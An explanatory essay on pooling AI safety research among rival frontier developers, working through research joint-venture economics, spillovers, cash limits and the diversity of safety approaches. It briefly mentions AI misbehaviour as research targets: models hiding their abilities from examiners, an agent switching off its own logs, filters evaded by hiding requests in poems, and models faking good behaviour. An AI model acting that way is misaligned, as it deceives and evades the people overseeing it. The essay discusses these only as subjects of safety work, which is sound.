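# Pooled Safety Research Among AI Developers: Duplicated Effort, Range of Approaches and Shortage of Cash

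## Safety research, pooling and duplication: the basic terms

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, or to detect and limit harm when they do not. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies compete for customers, staff and computer chips, and mostly run their safety research separately. Pooling is any arrangement in which rival developers share the costs, work or results of research.

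The case for pooling looks simplest when money is tight. Suppose two developers, both short of cash, each plan to spend $10 million building the same set of tests to show whether a model hides its abilities from the people examining it. Separately, they would spend $20 million and learn roughly the same thing twice. Together, they could build the tests once for $10 million, plus the cost of running a joint team. They could spend the savings, a little under $10 million, on a different kind of safety project or on training the next model, and the arrangement doesn't commit them to either.

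### What safety research consists of

Most safety research falls into five overlapping kinds. The largest share of published papers is about training models to behave well. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. For example, if raters prefer "I don't know" to an invented drug dose, the model learns to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing one.

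Interpretability researchers try to turn the numbers inside a model into concepts a person can understand. A researcher might feed a model many honest and dishonest statements, find the internal activity that separates them, then strengthen or weaken that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release, such as whether it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Monitoring covers models already in use. For example, a second model might read each command a coding agent issues and alert a person if the agent tries to switch off its own logs. Safeguards against misuse include classifiers, which are filters that screen requests and answers. Researchers build these filters and then attack them, perhaps by hiding a forbidden request inside a poem.

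All of this work uses staff, computing power and access to unreleased models, but in very different proportions. Interpretability research can often use smaller models, which is why Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, thought universities well suited to it. A pre-release evaluation requires access to the unreleased model, which developers guard closely but can grant to outsiders. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and let them see what its internal risk teams see. Those evaluators would be independent third parties, and giving a competitor the same access would be a larger step.

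Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That base excludes the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of its total compute would be smaller. Two papers use hypothetical splits. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a developer that gives 5% of all its compute to safety research, 50% to capability research (work that makes models more powerful) and 45% to customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example with 4% for safeguard classifiers and another 4% for research outside capabilities. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years.

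Safety research, model training and serving customers all draw on the same chips, and this is the most important fact for pooling. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If a joint project frees some of a safety team's chips, the company can immediately move them to training or to customers, unless a commitment prevents it.

### Public good and commercial asset

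Economists call something a public good when one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Safety findings largely fit this definition. If one developer shows that a training method teaches models to deceive, every other developer can avoid that method without making the finding less useful. People who never buy an AI product also benefit, since accidents can hurt bystanders. A company that receives only part of the benefit will tend to spend less on the research than the full benefit would justify.

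The same findings can also be worth money to a company that keeps them private. RLHF began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, and so easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing work of this sort can put a company at a commercial disadvantage, and they see no clear boundary between safety and capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a usable definition and also judged the boundary too fuzzy for any perfect classification. Security is another reason for secrecy. Publishing how a filter works helps people defeat it, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that evaluations for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers involve information that governments want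 to protect.

The spillover, written β, is the share of the benefit from one firm's research, from 0 to 1, that reaches rivals without payment. A freely published interpretability method might have a β close to 1, and the unpublished design of a misuse filter might have a β close to 0. As the spending model in the next section shows, the amount rivals spend on research, alone or together, depends heavily on β.

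Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early statement of the case for cooperation between developers. All three then worked at OpenAI. They described safety as a collective action problem: every company would prefer that all of them take care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners to move faster. Let p be the probability that a company gives to its rival taking care. Let a be its payoff if both take care, b if it alone does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Taking care is then the better choice when

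p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

With the invented values a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, the left side is 3p and the right side is 3p + 1, so cutting corners is the better choice however much the company trusts its rival. If c falls to 2, meaning that the company gains less by exploiting a careful rival, the right side becomes p + 1, and taking care is better whenever p is above one half.

Joint research is one of four strategies that Askell and colleagues propose for shifting these payoffs. If both companies have the solution to a safety problem, being careful takes less time, and a rival gains less by being careless. Joint work also shows each company what the other is doing, which can raise p. They suggest starting with formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property), shared benchmarks and shared datasets. They also list obstacles that still apply: research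 code is hard to separate from product plans and private infrastructure, and examining a system jointly can raise security concerns. The argument is theoretical and assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining investment in safety, which two companies could do without sharing any results.

### Five forms of pooling

The loosest form of pooling is sharing results. Each developer funds and runs its own research, then lets the others read the findings. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pretraining loss curve, a record of how well its models predict text before later stages of training, in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share such data. The curve tracks capability, though he offered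 it to help decide when to slow down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, issues reports on evaluations and mitigations for its member companies. Sharing results prevents duplication only if other developers see them before starting the same work.

Developers can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025 to find blind spots in their internal evaluations, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. In this arrangement, the companies share access to their models as well as their findings, but each keeps its own staff and research plan.

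Several developers pay into a common grant fund, and a committee awards grants from it, usually to outside researchers. The committee then chooses the research approach instead of the developers, at least for that part of their spending.

A shared facility or computing budget goes further, since the partners depend on the same equipment. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists pooled compute among the ways developers could collaborate, along with joint testing and reporting safety incidents. Partners could probably check that each had contributed its share, because compute is, according to Anthropic, "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Teams that share a cluster can still pursue different research ideas.

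The tightest form of pooling is a joint project with one management, budget and plan. Governments have done this where the cost was too much for one country. Bucknall and colleagues give the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor as examples, and add that by 2025 ITER was nine years behind schedule, with private fusion companies on course to overtake it. ITER's delay shows what a partner risks by giving up its own programme and waiting for the joint one, though a single reactor is weak evidence about software research, which needs no giant building.

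These forms of pooling differ at least as much in who chooses the research approach as in how much money they save. In a research joint venture, the form economists have modelled most closely, firms share research results but still compete to sell products. They can do this with or without a shared laboratory.

### Duplication and replication

Two teams duplicate each other when they do the same work and either team alone would have produced the same knowledge. Replication repeats work to check it, and it adds knowledge even when the result is the same. If two developers write nearly identical tests for hidden abilities and run them on similar models, neither knowing about the other, the second set adds almost no knowledge. But if one developer publishes its tests and reports that a model passed, and the other rebuilds them from the description and gets the same answer, outsiders have good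 reason to trust a result that previously rested on one company's word about its own product.

Some replication now takes very little effort. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an AI model receives a paper's original code and data and has to reproduce its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Rerunning the same code on the same data catches misreported numbers and broken scripts, but it doesn't reveal whether a test measures the wrong thing. A second team has to design its own test to find that out.

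This makes the saving from a merger harder to judge than the opening example suggests. Two companies that do the same project may check each other's work by accident, if their answers differ. A pool that cancels one team saves that team's full cost, but the companies lose the chance to find such a difference. That loss is trivial for a routine dataset, but it may be worth paying for both teams to run a test that a company will use to decide whether to release a model.

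### Measuring the range of approaches

An approach is a line of safety research whose success or failure is not fully determined by that of another line. The range of approaches is how many researchers pursue and how evenly they spread their effort among them. The crudest measure of range is a count of approaches. For example, Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found work in nine of their eleven categories.

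The 80 papers were spread unevenly across the nine categories, with 31 on human feedback, 19 on interpretability and only one in the smallest category. A standard way to account for unevenness is to square each category's share of the total, add the squares and divide 1 by the sum. Nine equal categories would score 9, and a field with everything in one category would score 1. The 80 papers score about 4.2, so effort was about as concentrated as if the companies had divided it equally among four categories.

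Spending would be a better measure than paper counts, which give a short theoretical note the same weight as an experiment that used thousands of chips. Paper counts also miss unpublished work and some published work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tallied posts on company websites, and one reader noticed that it had probably missed the many safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate site.

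A count of approaches or an evenness score does not show whether the approaches would fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety techniques, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

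Even a small shared weakness accounts for most of the chance that all the techniques fail together. If each of the ten techniques still has a one in ten chance of failure, but a tenth of that chance comes from a single condition that defeats all ten, the chance of total failure is about one in a hundred. That is a hundred million times higher than if the failures were independent. An eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly change the chance of total failure, whereas one that withstood the condition would cut it by about nine tenths.

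Dung and Mai then compared seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that learns early to fake good behaviour. They judged RLHF, its variant with AI raters, and a method in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one to be vulnerable to the same five conditions. By the definition above, these are closer to one approach than three. Two other techniques overlapped much less: debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly. Only one condition clearly defeated both. Dung and Mai call their judgements exploratory, and their table is inconsistent with their text on one technique, iterated amplification. Still, this is the right sort of comparison for a pool to make before deciding which of two projects to drop.

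### Two separate questions

Whether a pool removes duplication is a separate question from how it affects the range of approaches. Lawfare argues that companies that collaborate need not end up with similar products, because they would still compete on their particular strengths. But companies with quite different products could all rely on the same safety method. The table uses the earlier example of two developers with $10 million each, leaves out the cost of running a joint team, and labels two safety approaches A and B.

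| Separate plans | What the pool does | Safety spending | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plan A | Runs A once and spends the saving on B | Stays at $20 million | From one to two |
| Both plan A | Runs A once and spends the saving outside safety | Falls to $10 million | Stays at one |
| One plans A, the other B | Keeps A and drops B | Falls to $10 million | From two to one |

The first two rows begin with the same plans and save the same $10 million on A. In the first row, going from one approach to two is a real gain only if B can succeed where A fails. A company struggling to pay for its chips has an obvious reason to end up in the second row. The third row contains no duplication, but a manager may mistake two teams trying different solutions to the same problem for duplicates and merge them.

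## How a research joint venture changes spending

In the $10 million example, both developers had fixed plans and the pool only rearranged them. A real pool would also change how much each company wants to spend. A company that has to share its results with a rival may do less research, while two companies that set their budgets together may do more or less than before. Economists worked out most of the logic in the 1980s and 1990s for firms that do research to lower their production costs. They found that joint budgets increase research when much of the benefit would have leaked to the rival anyway, and reduce it when little would have.

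Most later work starts from the model in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. In the main comparison, they choose their research either together or separately, but always compete in the market.

### The model

The two firms make the same product. If they produce Q units between them, the price is a − bQ, so each extra unit lowers the price by b. Before any research a unit costs A to make. Firm i can cut its unit cost by x_i through its own research, and it gets a share β of its rival's cut for nothing, so its unit cost is

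A − x_i − βx_j.

The firm must spend γx²/2 on research to cut its own cost by x. Doubling the cut therefore quadruples the spending, which is how the model represents diminishing returns.

The way to solve such a model is to start from the last decision. Once the firms know their costs, each picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. For unit costs c_i and c_j this gives firm i an output of (a − 2c_i + c_j)/3b, and putting in the costs above gives

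q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b.

Each unit of firm i's own research adds 2 inside the brackets because it lowers the firm's cost, and subtracts β because it also lowers the rival's cost. Each unit of the rival's research adds 2β because firm i picks up part of the finding, and subtracts 1 because it makes the rival a stronger competitor. Firm i's profit on sales is bq_i².

Now go back to the research decision. A firm acting alone raises x_i until the last unit adds no more to its profit on sales than it costs. The last unit adds 2(2 − β)q_i/3 and costs γx_i. The firms are identical, so both end up at the same x, and setting gain equal to cost gives

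(2 − β)[(a − A) + (1 + β)x] = 4.5bγx.

Solving for x gives the research each firm does when they choose separately:

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

If the firms choose their research jointly, each also counts what its work does to the other's profit. One more unit of research by firm i changes its rival's output by (2β − 1)/3b. Adding 2β − 1 to the firm's own 2 − β gives 1 + β, and the rest of the calculation is the same:

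x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²).

### Why the ranking flips at one half

The two formulas differ only because of 2β − 1, the effect of one firm's research on the other's output. Firms ignore this effect when they decide separately and count it when they decide jointly. When β is below 0.5, the effect is negative because the research takes more business from the rival than it gives back in free knowledge, so firms deciding jointly do less research. When β is above 0.5, the rival gains on balance, so they do more. At exactly 0.5, the lost business and the free knowledge cancel out, and firms do the same amount of research either way.

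The table uses a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, so research of x costs x². Each firm's unit cost falls by (1 + β)x, which includes what it learns from the other firm.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Cut in unit cost, separate | Cut in unit cost, joint | Profit per firm, separate | Profit per firm, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 12.31 | 13.23 |
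| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 14.81 | 14.81 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 3.16 | 5.63 | 16.16 | 17.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 8.00 | 16.33 | 20.00 |

Since costs can't fall below zero, the bottom row only makes sense if A is at least 8.

At β = 0.2, the joint decision cuts each firm's research spending from 6.93 to 2.52 and leaves both firms better off. Pais and co-authors describe rivals' research at low spillovers as a prisoner's dilemma, and this example fits. If both firms hold research at 1.59, each earns 13.23. If one secretly raises its research to 2.83, it earns 14.21 and the other earns 11.32. If each follows its own interest, each earns 12.31. Their customers gain from this competition because it lowers costs and therefore prices.

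A joint budget removes a firm's temptation to rely on its rival's research. Belleflamme (2010) explains in *R&D cooperation or competition?* that this temptation arises when spillovers are large, because the firm then gains little advantage over its rival by doing research itself.

The exact figure of 0.5 depends on the assumptions. *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries* (Leahy and Neary, 1997) allows for many firms, other demand curves and price competition, and finds a threshold between 0 and 1. *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers* (Lambertini and Rossini, 2004) assumes that research can never reduce costs to zero, and still finds that joint budgets benefit society only when β is above 0.5. So the flip itself looks solid, but one can't conclude much from whether a real β is 0.45 or 0.55.

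If the model applied to AI safety, a joint budget would raise spending on freely published interpretability methods and lower spending on secret misuse filters. How much safety findings spill over between developers is an empirical question.

### Who gains from the agreement

A joint budget can't lower the firms' combined profit, since they could always agree to go on as before, but their customers may lose. At β = 0.2, the two firms together gain 1.83 from choosing research jointly, while consumer surplus (the gap between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay) falls by 6.98. At β = 0.8, the firms gain 2.40 and consumers gain 15.78. By d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formula, the level of research at β = 0.2 that would be best for firms and consumers together is 4.69 per firm, compared with 2.63 when the firms choose separately and 1.59 when they choose jointly.

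They also considered firms that cooperate on sales as well as research, and so act as a monopoly. At β = 0.8 research rises further, to 3.78 per firm, because a monopoly keeps more of the gains from research. Total output falls to 8.40, compared with 10.42 when the firms cooperate on research alone and 8.77 when they don't cooperate at all. Buyers therefore pay more than they would without any cooperation, even though unit costs fall by more than twice as much.

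In *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, Katz (1986) found that industry-wide research agreements tend to help society when competition in the product market is weak, when findings would spill over without the agreement, when firms are technically able to share a lot, and when the subject is basic research rather than development. Basic interpretability work probably meets most of these conditions, but frontier developers compete hard for customers, which makes an industry-wide agreement less likely to help.

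Leahy and Neary are less enthusiastic about encouraging such agreements. They argue that joint research is always profitable for the firms, so government encouragement is probably unnecessary in the cases where it would do good. In their two-firm simulations with high spillovers, joint research raised total welfare only slightly above that of a full cartel. They expect little benefit from relaxing antitrust law to promote joint research, and think lax competition policy is likely to do serious harm.

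The claim that encouragement is unnecessary assumes that firms need no time or money to reach an agreement. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) cites a US Department of Commerce estimate that partners need at least a year to agree on a research agenda. A developer that expects to run out of cash in six months can't wait that long, however profitable the venture would be.

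### Sharing results without sharing budgets

So far the firms have set budgets together without sharing more results than before. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) treats sharing results and coordinating budgets as separate decisions, which gives four regimes. In R&D competition, firms do neither. In an R&D cartel, they coordinate budgets but share nothing extra, which is the case d'Aspremont and Jacquemin studied. In a competitive research joint venture, they share all their results but set their own budgets. In a research joint venture cartel, they share all their results and coordinate budgets.

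Full sharing raises β to 1, so the bottom row of the table covers both kinds of venture. Suppose β was 0.2 before the agreement. If the firms share everything but keep separate budgets, research per firm drops from 2.63 to 1.43. Unit cost falls by 2.86 instead of 3.16, and prices end up slightly higher. If the firms also set their budgets together, research per firm rises to 4.00. Kamien and colleagues found the same ranking in their version of the model. A venture with separate budgets led to less technological improvement and higher prices than independent research, while a venture with joint budgets usually produced the largest combined benefit for firms and consumers.

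The reason is free-riding. Suppose the firms agree to share all their findings and to do 4.00 units of research each, but nothing binds them to that amount. If one firm does its 4.00 units, the other earns the most by doing only 1.75. It still receives all of its partner's findings, so both firms have the same production costs and sell the same amount. The firm that cut back earns 24.50 and its partner earns 11.56, whereas each would have earned 20.00 if both had done the agreed research. Knowing this, the partner cuts back as well, and each firm's research falls towards 1.43 units.

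Firms may still be happy to sign such an agreement. Each earns 16.33 when they share research but set separate budgets, compared with 12.31 before, mostly because it spends much less on research. Katz similarly found that royalty-free cross-licensing, in which firms let each other use their inventions without payment, lowers innovation for any number of firms, even though sharing makes research more efficient. Developers that promise to share all their safety findings with one another would therefore have reason to set minimum research budgets in the same agreement.

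Full sharing is a strong assumption. Atallah calls the usual choices in this literature, no extra sharing or perfect sharing, arbitrary. In his model, what partners tell each other also leaks to firms outside the venture. As leakage rises, members do less research, and if it rises far enough, they stop sharing. He also cites a survey of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which covered an entire industry, so ventures normally have outsiders. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) examines whether one venture for the whole industry is better than several competing ones.

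Research results can be hard to use even when they are fully shared. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) starts from evidence that a firm has to do its own research to make use of anyone else's. If difficulty runs from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible), a difficulty of 0.3 reduces a nominal spillover of 1 to an effective 0.40 in one of the forms the paper considers. Because that is below one-half, a joint budget would reduce research even though the partners hide nothing. An interpretability method that only works for people who already do interpretability would be an example.

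### Whether spending or results spill over

The model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also implicitly assumes that one laboratory never repeats another's work. Results spill over, so if one firm's research cuts its own cost by 1, the other firm's cost falls by β. If β = 1 and each firm spends 1, each laboratory's research cuts costs by 1, and each firm's cost falls by 2 in total. A single laboratory with the whole budget of 2 would achieve a cut of only √2, or about 1.41, because research has diminishing returns. Splitting the money between two laboratories is therefore always better in this model.

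Kamien and colleagues instead assume that spending spills over. A share β of the rival's budget counts as if the firm had spent it, and diminishing returns apply to the total. With β = 1, two laboratories that spend 1 each achieve the same 1.41 as a single laboratory that spends 2. Amir (2000) compared the two approaches in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* and judged them fundamentally different. Lambertini and Rossini cite him for the view that a change of units turns one into the other in a special case. Amir does give an argument that makes the two research processes equivalent, but adds that some key conclusions still differ between them.

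The table covers all four regimes under both assumptions, with a starting spillover of 0.2 and the same values as before. It assumes that research costs the same for a firm working entirely alone and that the two firms spend equal amounts.

| Regime | Spending per firm, results spill over | Cut in unit cost, results spill over | Spending per firm, spending spills over | Cut in unit cost, spending spills over |
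|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, no extra sharing | 6.93 | 3.16 | 5.21 | 2.50 |
| Joint budgets, no extra sharing | 2.52 | 1.90 | 1.97 | 1.54 |
| Separate budgets, full sharing | 2.04 | 2.86 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| Joint budgets, full sharing | 16.00 | 8.00 | 4.08 | 2.86 |

Whether results or spending spill over, sharing results without joint budgets slows progress, and doing both gives the largest fall in costs. If results spill over, a venture with joint budgets more than doubles what each firm spends, from 6.93 to 16.00. If spending spills over, the same venture lowers each firm's spending from 5.21 to 4.08 but still cuts costs by more than before. As Hinloopen (1998) warns in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, a fall in research spending after an agreement need not mean a fall in effective research. Anyone judging a pool of safety teams by its budget could therefore mistake a rise in effective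 research for a fall.

The larger numbers also deserve less trust. In an earlier version of his paper from 1998, Amir argued on three grounds that the model in which results spill over is invalid for large spillovers. *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D* (2008) also finds that adding up firms' results generally fits badly with diminishing returns, unless the spillover or the cost of research meets certain restrictions. The cut of 8.00 is best read as showing only the direction of the change, because it assumes that two laboratories' work never overlaps, which a pool of safety researchers would need to check.

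### A limit on cash

So far, the firms can spend as much on research as they find profitable. A firm short of cash can't, so suppose each firm can spend at most 1. With γ = 2, that buys research of 1, which is less than any firm in the first table wants to do, so each firm spends its whole limit whether the two decide jointly or separately. The flip at one half disappears, and only how much they share still matters.

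At β = 0.2, each firm working separately cuts its unit cost by 1.2, with 1 coming from its own research and 0.2 from its rival's. If the firms share everything and do the same amount of research, each cuts its unit cost by 2. They could instead keep the cut at 1.2, in which case each would do research of 0.6, which costs 0.36, and free 64% of its research budget.

The 64% figure assumes that the two firms' results add up. If spending spills over instead, the separate firms achieve a cut of 1.10, and matching it in a pool costs each of them 0.6, which frees 40%. If the two laboratories would have done exactly the same work, the pool can close one and split the cost of the other, which frees 50%, as in the example of the two $10 million test suites. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a forecast of savings depends on the assumed overlap.

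Free-riding may also matter less when cash is short. If results spill over, firms that share everything but set their own budgets each want to spend 2.04. A cash limit of 1 therefore still constrains them, and an agreement to share works as well as a joint budget. If spending spills over, each firm wants to spend only 0.78 and leaves some of its budget unused.

The pool may not keep the 64%. With full sharing, each firm earns 16.00 in profit on sales if the whole limit is spent and 13.94 if spending stops at 0.36. Stopping there means giving up 2.06 in profit to keep 0.64 in cash, which makes sense only if each unit of cash is worth more than about 3.2 elsewhere. Firms that do research to lower their own costs would normally put the saving back into research. A developer that has to pay for its chips next month might well value cash that highly, and safety research may bring it much less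 profit than a cut in costs would. Hinloopen adds that partners may be able to borrow on better terms together than alone, in which case the pool would raise the spending limit.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model has only one kind of research, with or without the cash limit added here. Firms can therefore use the money they save to buy more of that research or spend it on something else, but they cannot move it from approach A to approach B. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin say that they ignore "many crucial aspects of R&D activities". Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2022) say in *Research Joint Ventures* that nobody before them had analysed ventures in which firms explicitly choose among projects.

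### Research that prevents harm to others

Safety research often lowers the risk that a system hurts somebody, rather than the cost of producing it. To adapt the model to this case, suppose the expected harm from firm i's system falls by x_i + βx_j, and the firm bears only a share s of that harm, through lawsuits or repairs, while outsiders bear the rest. Suppose also that customers ignore safety when choosing between the firms, so research takes no business from the rival.

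A firm deciding alone does research until the cost of one more unit equals the harm that unit would spare the firm, so x = s/γ. Two firms deciding jointly also count the harm that each firm's findings spare the other, so x = s(1 + β)/γ. If they counted harm to everyone, they would choose x = (1 + β)/γ.

When research doesn't take business from rivals, a joint budget raises research whenever β is above zero, not only when it is above one half. This agrees with Leahy and Neary's result for firms that don't use research to influence their rival's later output. But if s = 0.1, β = 0.8 and γ = 2, separate firms do research of 0.05, joint firms do 0.09, and the best level for everyone is 0.90. Pooling raises research by 80% but leaves it at a tenth of the best level, because the people who bear most of the harm are not part of the pool. Liability rules that raise s would address that larger gap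 directly.

An accident at one company can also harm the others. If a disaster at one developer led regulators to restrict all developers, each would gain from the others' safety, and a joint budget would raise research even if no findings spilled over (β = 0).

If customers do care about safety, a developer can take business from its rival by making a safer product. Say a bank is choosing between two developers' agents and will buy the one less likely to leak its records. Each developer has reason to spend heavily on preventing leaks, because that could win it the contract. Two developers that maximise their combined profit gain nothing from this contest, since any contract one wins, the other loses. When spillover is low, they might agree to each spend less on preventing leaks than they would have alone.

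## How rivals and pools choose among approaches

The spending model covers how much research each firm does. Other models fix the number of research teams and let firms choose what each team works on. Most of these models predict that rivals choose projects that are too similar, because a firm that tries something different helps its rival and gets nothing in return. A pool can correct this only if it will pay for an approach that its members think less likely to work.

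### Two developers and two approaches

Suppose two rival developers each have one safety team, and both want a way to detect when a model hides its abilities. Approach A works with probability 0.5 and approach B with probability 0.3, independently. Two teams on the same approach succeed or fail together. A developer that succeeds alone wins a prize worth 1, perhaps a contract with a cautious bank. If both succeed, they split the prize.

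If both choose A, each expects 0.25, which is half the prize half the time. A developer that moves to B expects 0.225, with 0.15 from winning the whole prize when B works and A fails, and 0.075 from winning half the prize when both work.

| First developer | Second developer | First expects | Second expects | Chance that anyone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A | B | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.65 |
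| B | B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Approach A pays better whatever the rival does, so both developers choose it and the chance of any success is 0.5. A pool that wanted to maximise that chance would run both approaches, raising it to 0.65. If the members shared the prize equally, each would expect 0.325 of it instead of 0.25, so both would have a reason to join.

Without a pool, a developer that moves from A to B loses 0.025, while its rival gains 0.175. The rival could offer to pay for the move, but the two would first have to tell each other what their teams were doing.

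The result depends on the numbers in the example. If B's chance of success were above one third, the second developer would move to B without any encouragement. The example also assumes that two teams on A either both succeed or both fail. If their results were independent, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, and the pool should put both teams on A. Putting both teams on A and splitting them between A and B are equally good when the correlation between the results of two teams on A is 0.4. A pool therefore needs a rough estimate of how often two teams using the same approach get different results before it moves one from A to B.

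### Why rivals end up too close together

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, two firms each choose a project from a line. Projects near the middle are cheapest, and projects farther apart have less similar results. Society benefits only from the better result, and the firm that produces it receives its full value. The firms still choose projects that are too similar. When one firm moves away from the other, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in cases where the first firm fails. The first firm ignores this benefit, which corresponds to the 0.175 in the example.

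They found the same bias when research either succeeds or fails, even if the winner receives less than the full social value. They called their conclusion tentative and explicitly excluded work that confirms an earlier discovery. The assumption that only the best result counts also fits safety research imperfectly, because a developer can use two working safeguards at once. That would make B more valuable to society than the example suggests.

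Rivals crowd into the same approach when the alternative is somewhat worse or more expensive, as a newer safety approach often will be. If B were as good as A, with a success probability of 0.5, a developer would expect 0.375 from moving to B and only 0.25 from staying, so the two developers would choose different approaches on their own. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that if unusual projects cost no more, both the market and society would choose projects as far apart as possible. This is consistent with the finding of Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation in itself.

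Firms can also crowd into the same problem. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) study researchers who choose among problems of different value, but not among approaches to the same problem. Researchers keep joining the most rewarding problem until the average reward per person is no higher than elsewhere. The best allocation for society depends instead on how much one more person adds to each problem. Too many people end up on the crowded problem because an extra person there adds less than the average.

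Their two-person example shows how time makes this worse. One problem is worth 3 and the other 1. A single researcher solves a given problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. Over one period, society does equally well whether both work on the valuable problem or they split up, since the expected value is 1.5 either way. With a second period, splitting up is slightly better, at about 2.55 against 2.50, because the valuable problem can be solved later if the first attempt fails, but competing researchers both choose it from the start anyway.

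That loss is only about 2%. In a rough calculation with many problems and no second chance, Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that the best allocation would gain at most about 20%, and they expect losses over time to be much larger. Patents don't help, because they give rights over solutions, and the loss arises because nobody owns an unsolved problem. They suggest subsidies for less profitable lines of research, and mention private consortia as a possible source of the money. A pool of developers could do this by funding work on hidden abilities while each member pays for its own misuse filters.

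### When competition widens the range

If a third developer joins the example and all three choose A, each expects about 0.167. One of them can raise this to 0.20 by moving to B, because staying with A means sharing the prize with two others. One of the three therefore chooses B, and the chance of success rises to 0.65 without a pool. If one developer then left the market, the other two would both work on A and the chance would fall back to 0.5.

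*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) finds a similar effect in a fuller model. Firms choose from many approaches, exactly one of which will work. All are equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to pursue. Cheap approaches attract more firms, which makes winning with them less profitable, so some firms pay for expensive ones. Reducing the number of firms, for example through a merger, lowers both variety and duplication or changes neither. Fiercer competition raises variety and reduces duplication.

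The assumption that only one approach can work gives firms more reason to spread out. If A and B could never both succeed, a developer working alone on B would never share the prize. Its expected payoff would be 0.3, compared with 0.25 from joining its rival on A, so even two developers would choose different approaches. Letina still found that the market always invests too little in variety in a large class of models where firms sell the same product.

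His main example is the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. The merger would have reduced the Department of Defense's suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. The government paid for most of the research anyway, and its main worry was that fewer companies would try fewer approaches.

Unlike merged firms, members of a research joint venture still compete to sell products. Letina also allows that a merger might not reduce variety if it makes research more efficient. His result is therefore a reason to watch which approaches a pool drops, but only weak evidence that pools in general reduce variety.

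Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2019), in *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, consider projects that differ in both profit and social value. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani's summary, firms put too much effort into the more profitable project and too little into the more socially valuable one. A merger reduces the excess effort but does not correct the shortfall. A pool of developers could have the same weakness if its members chose projects by their commercial value.

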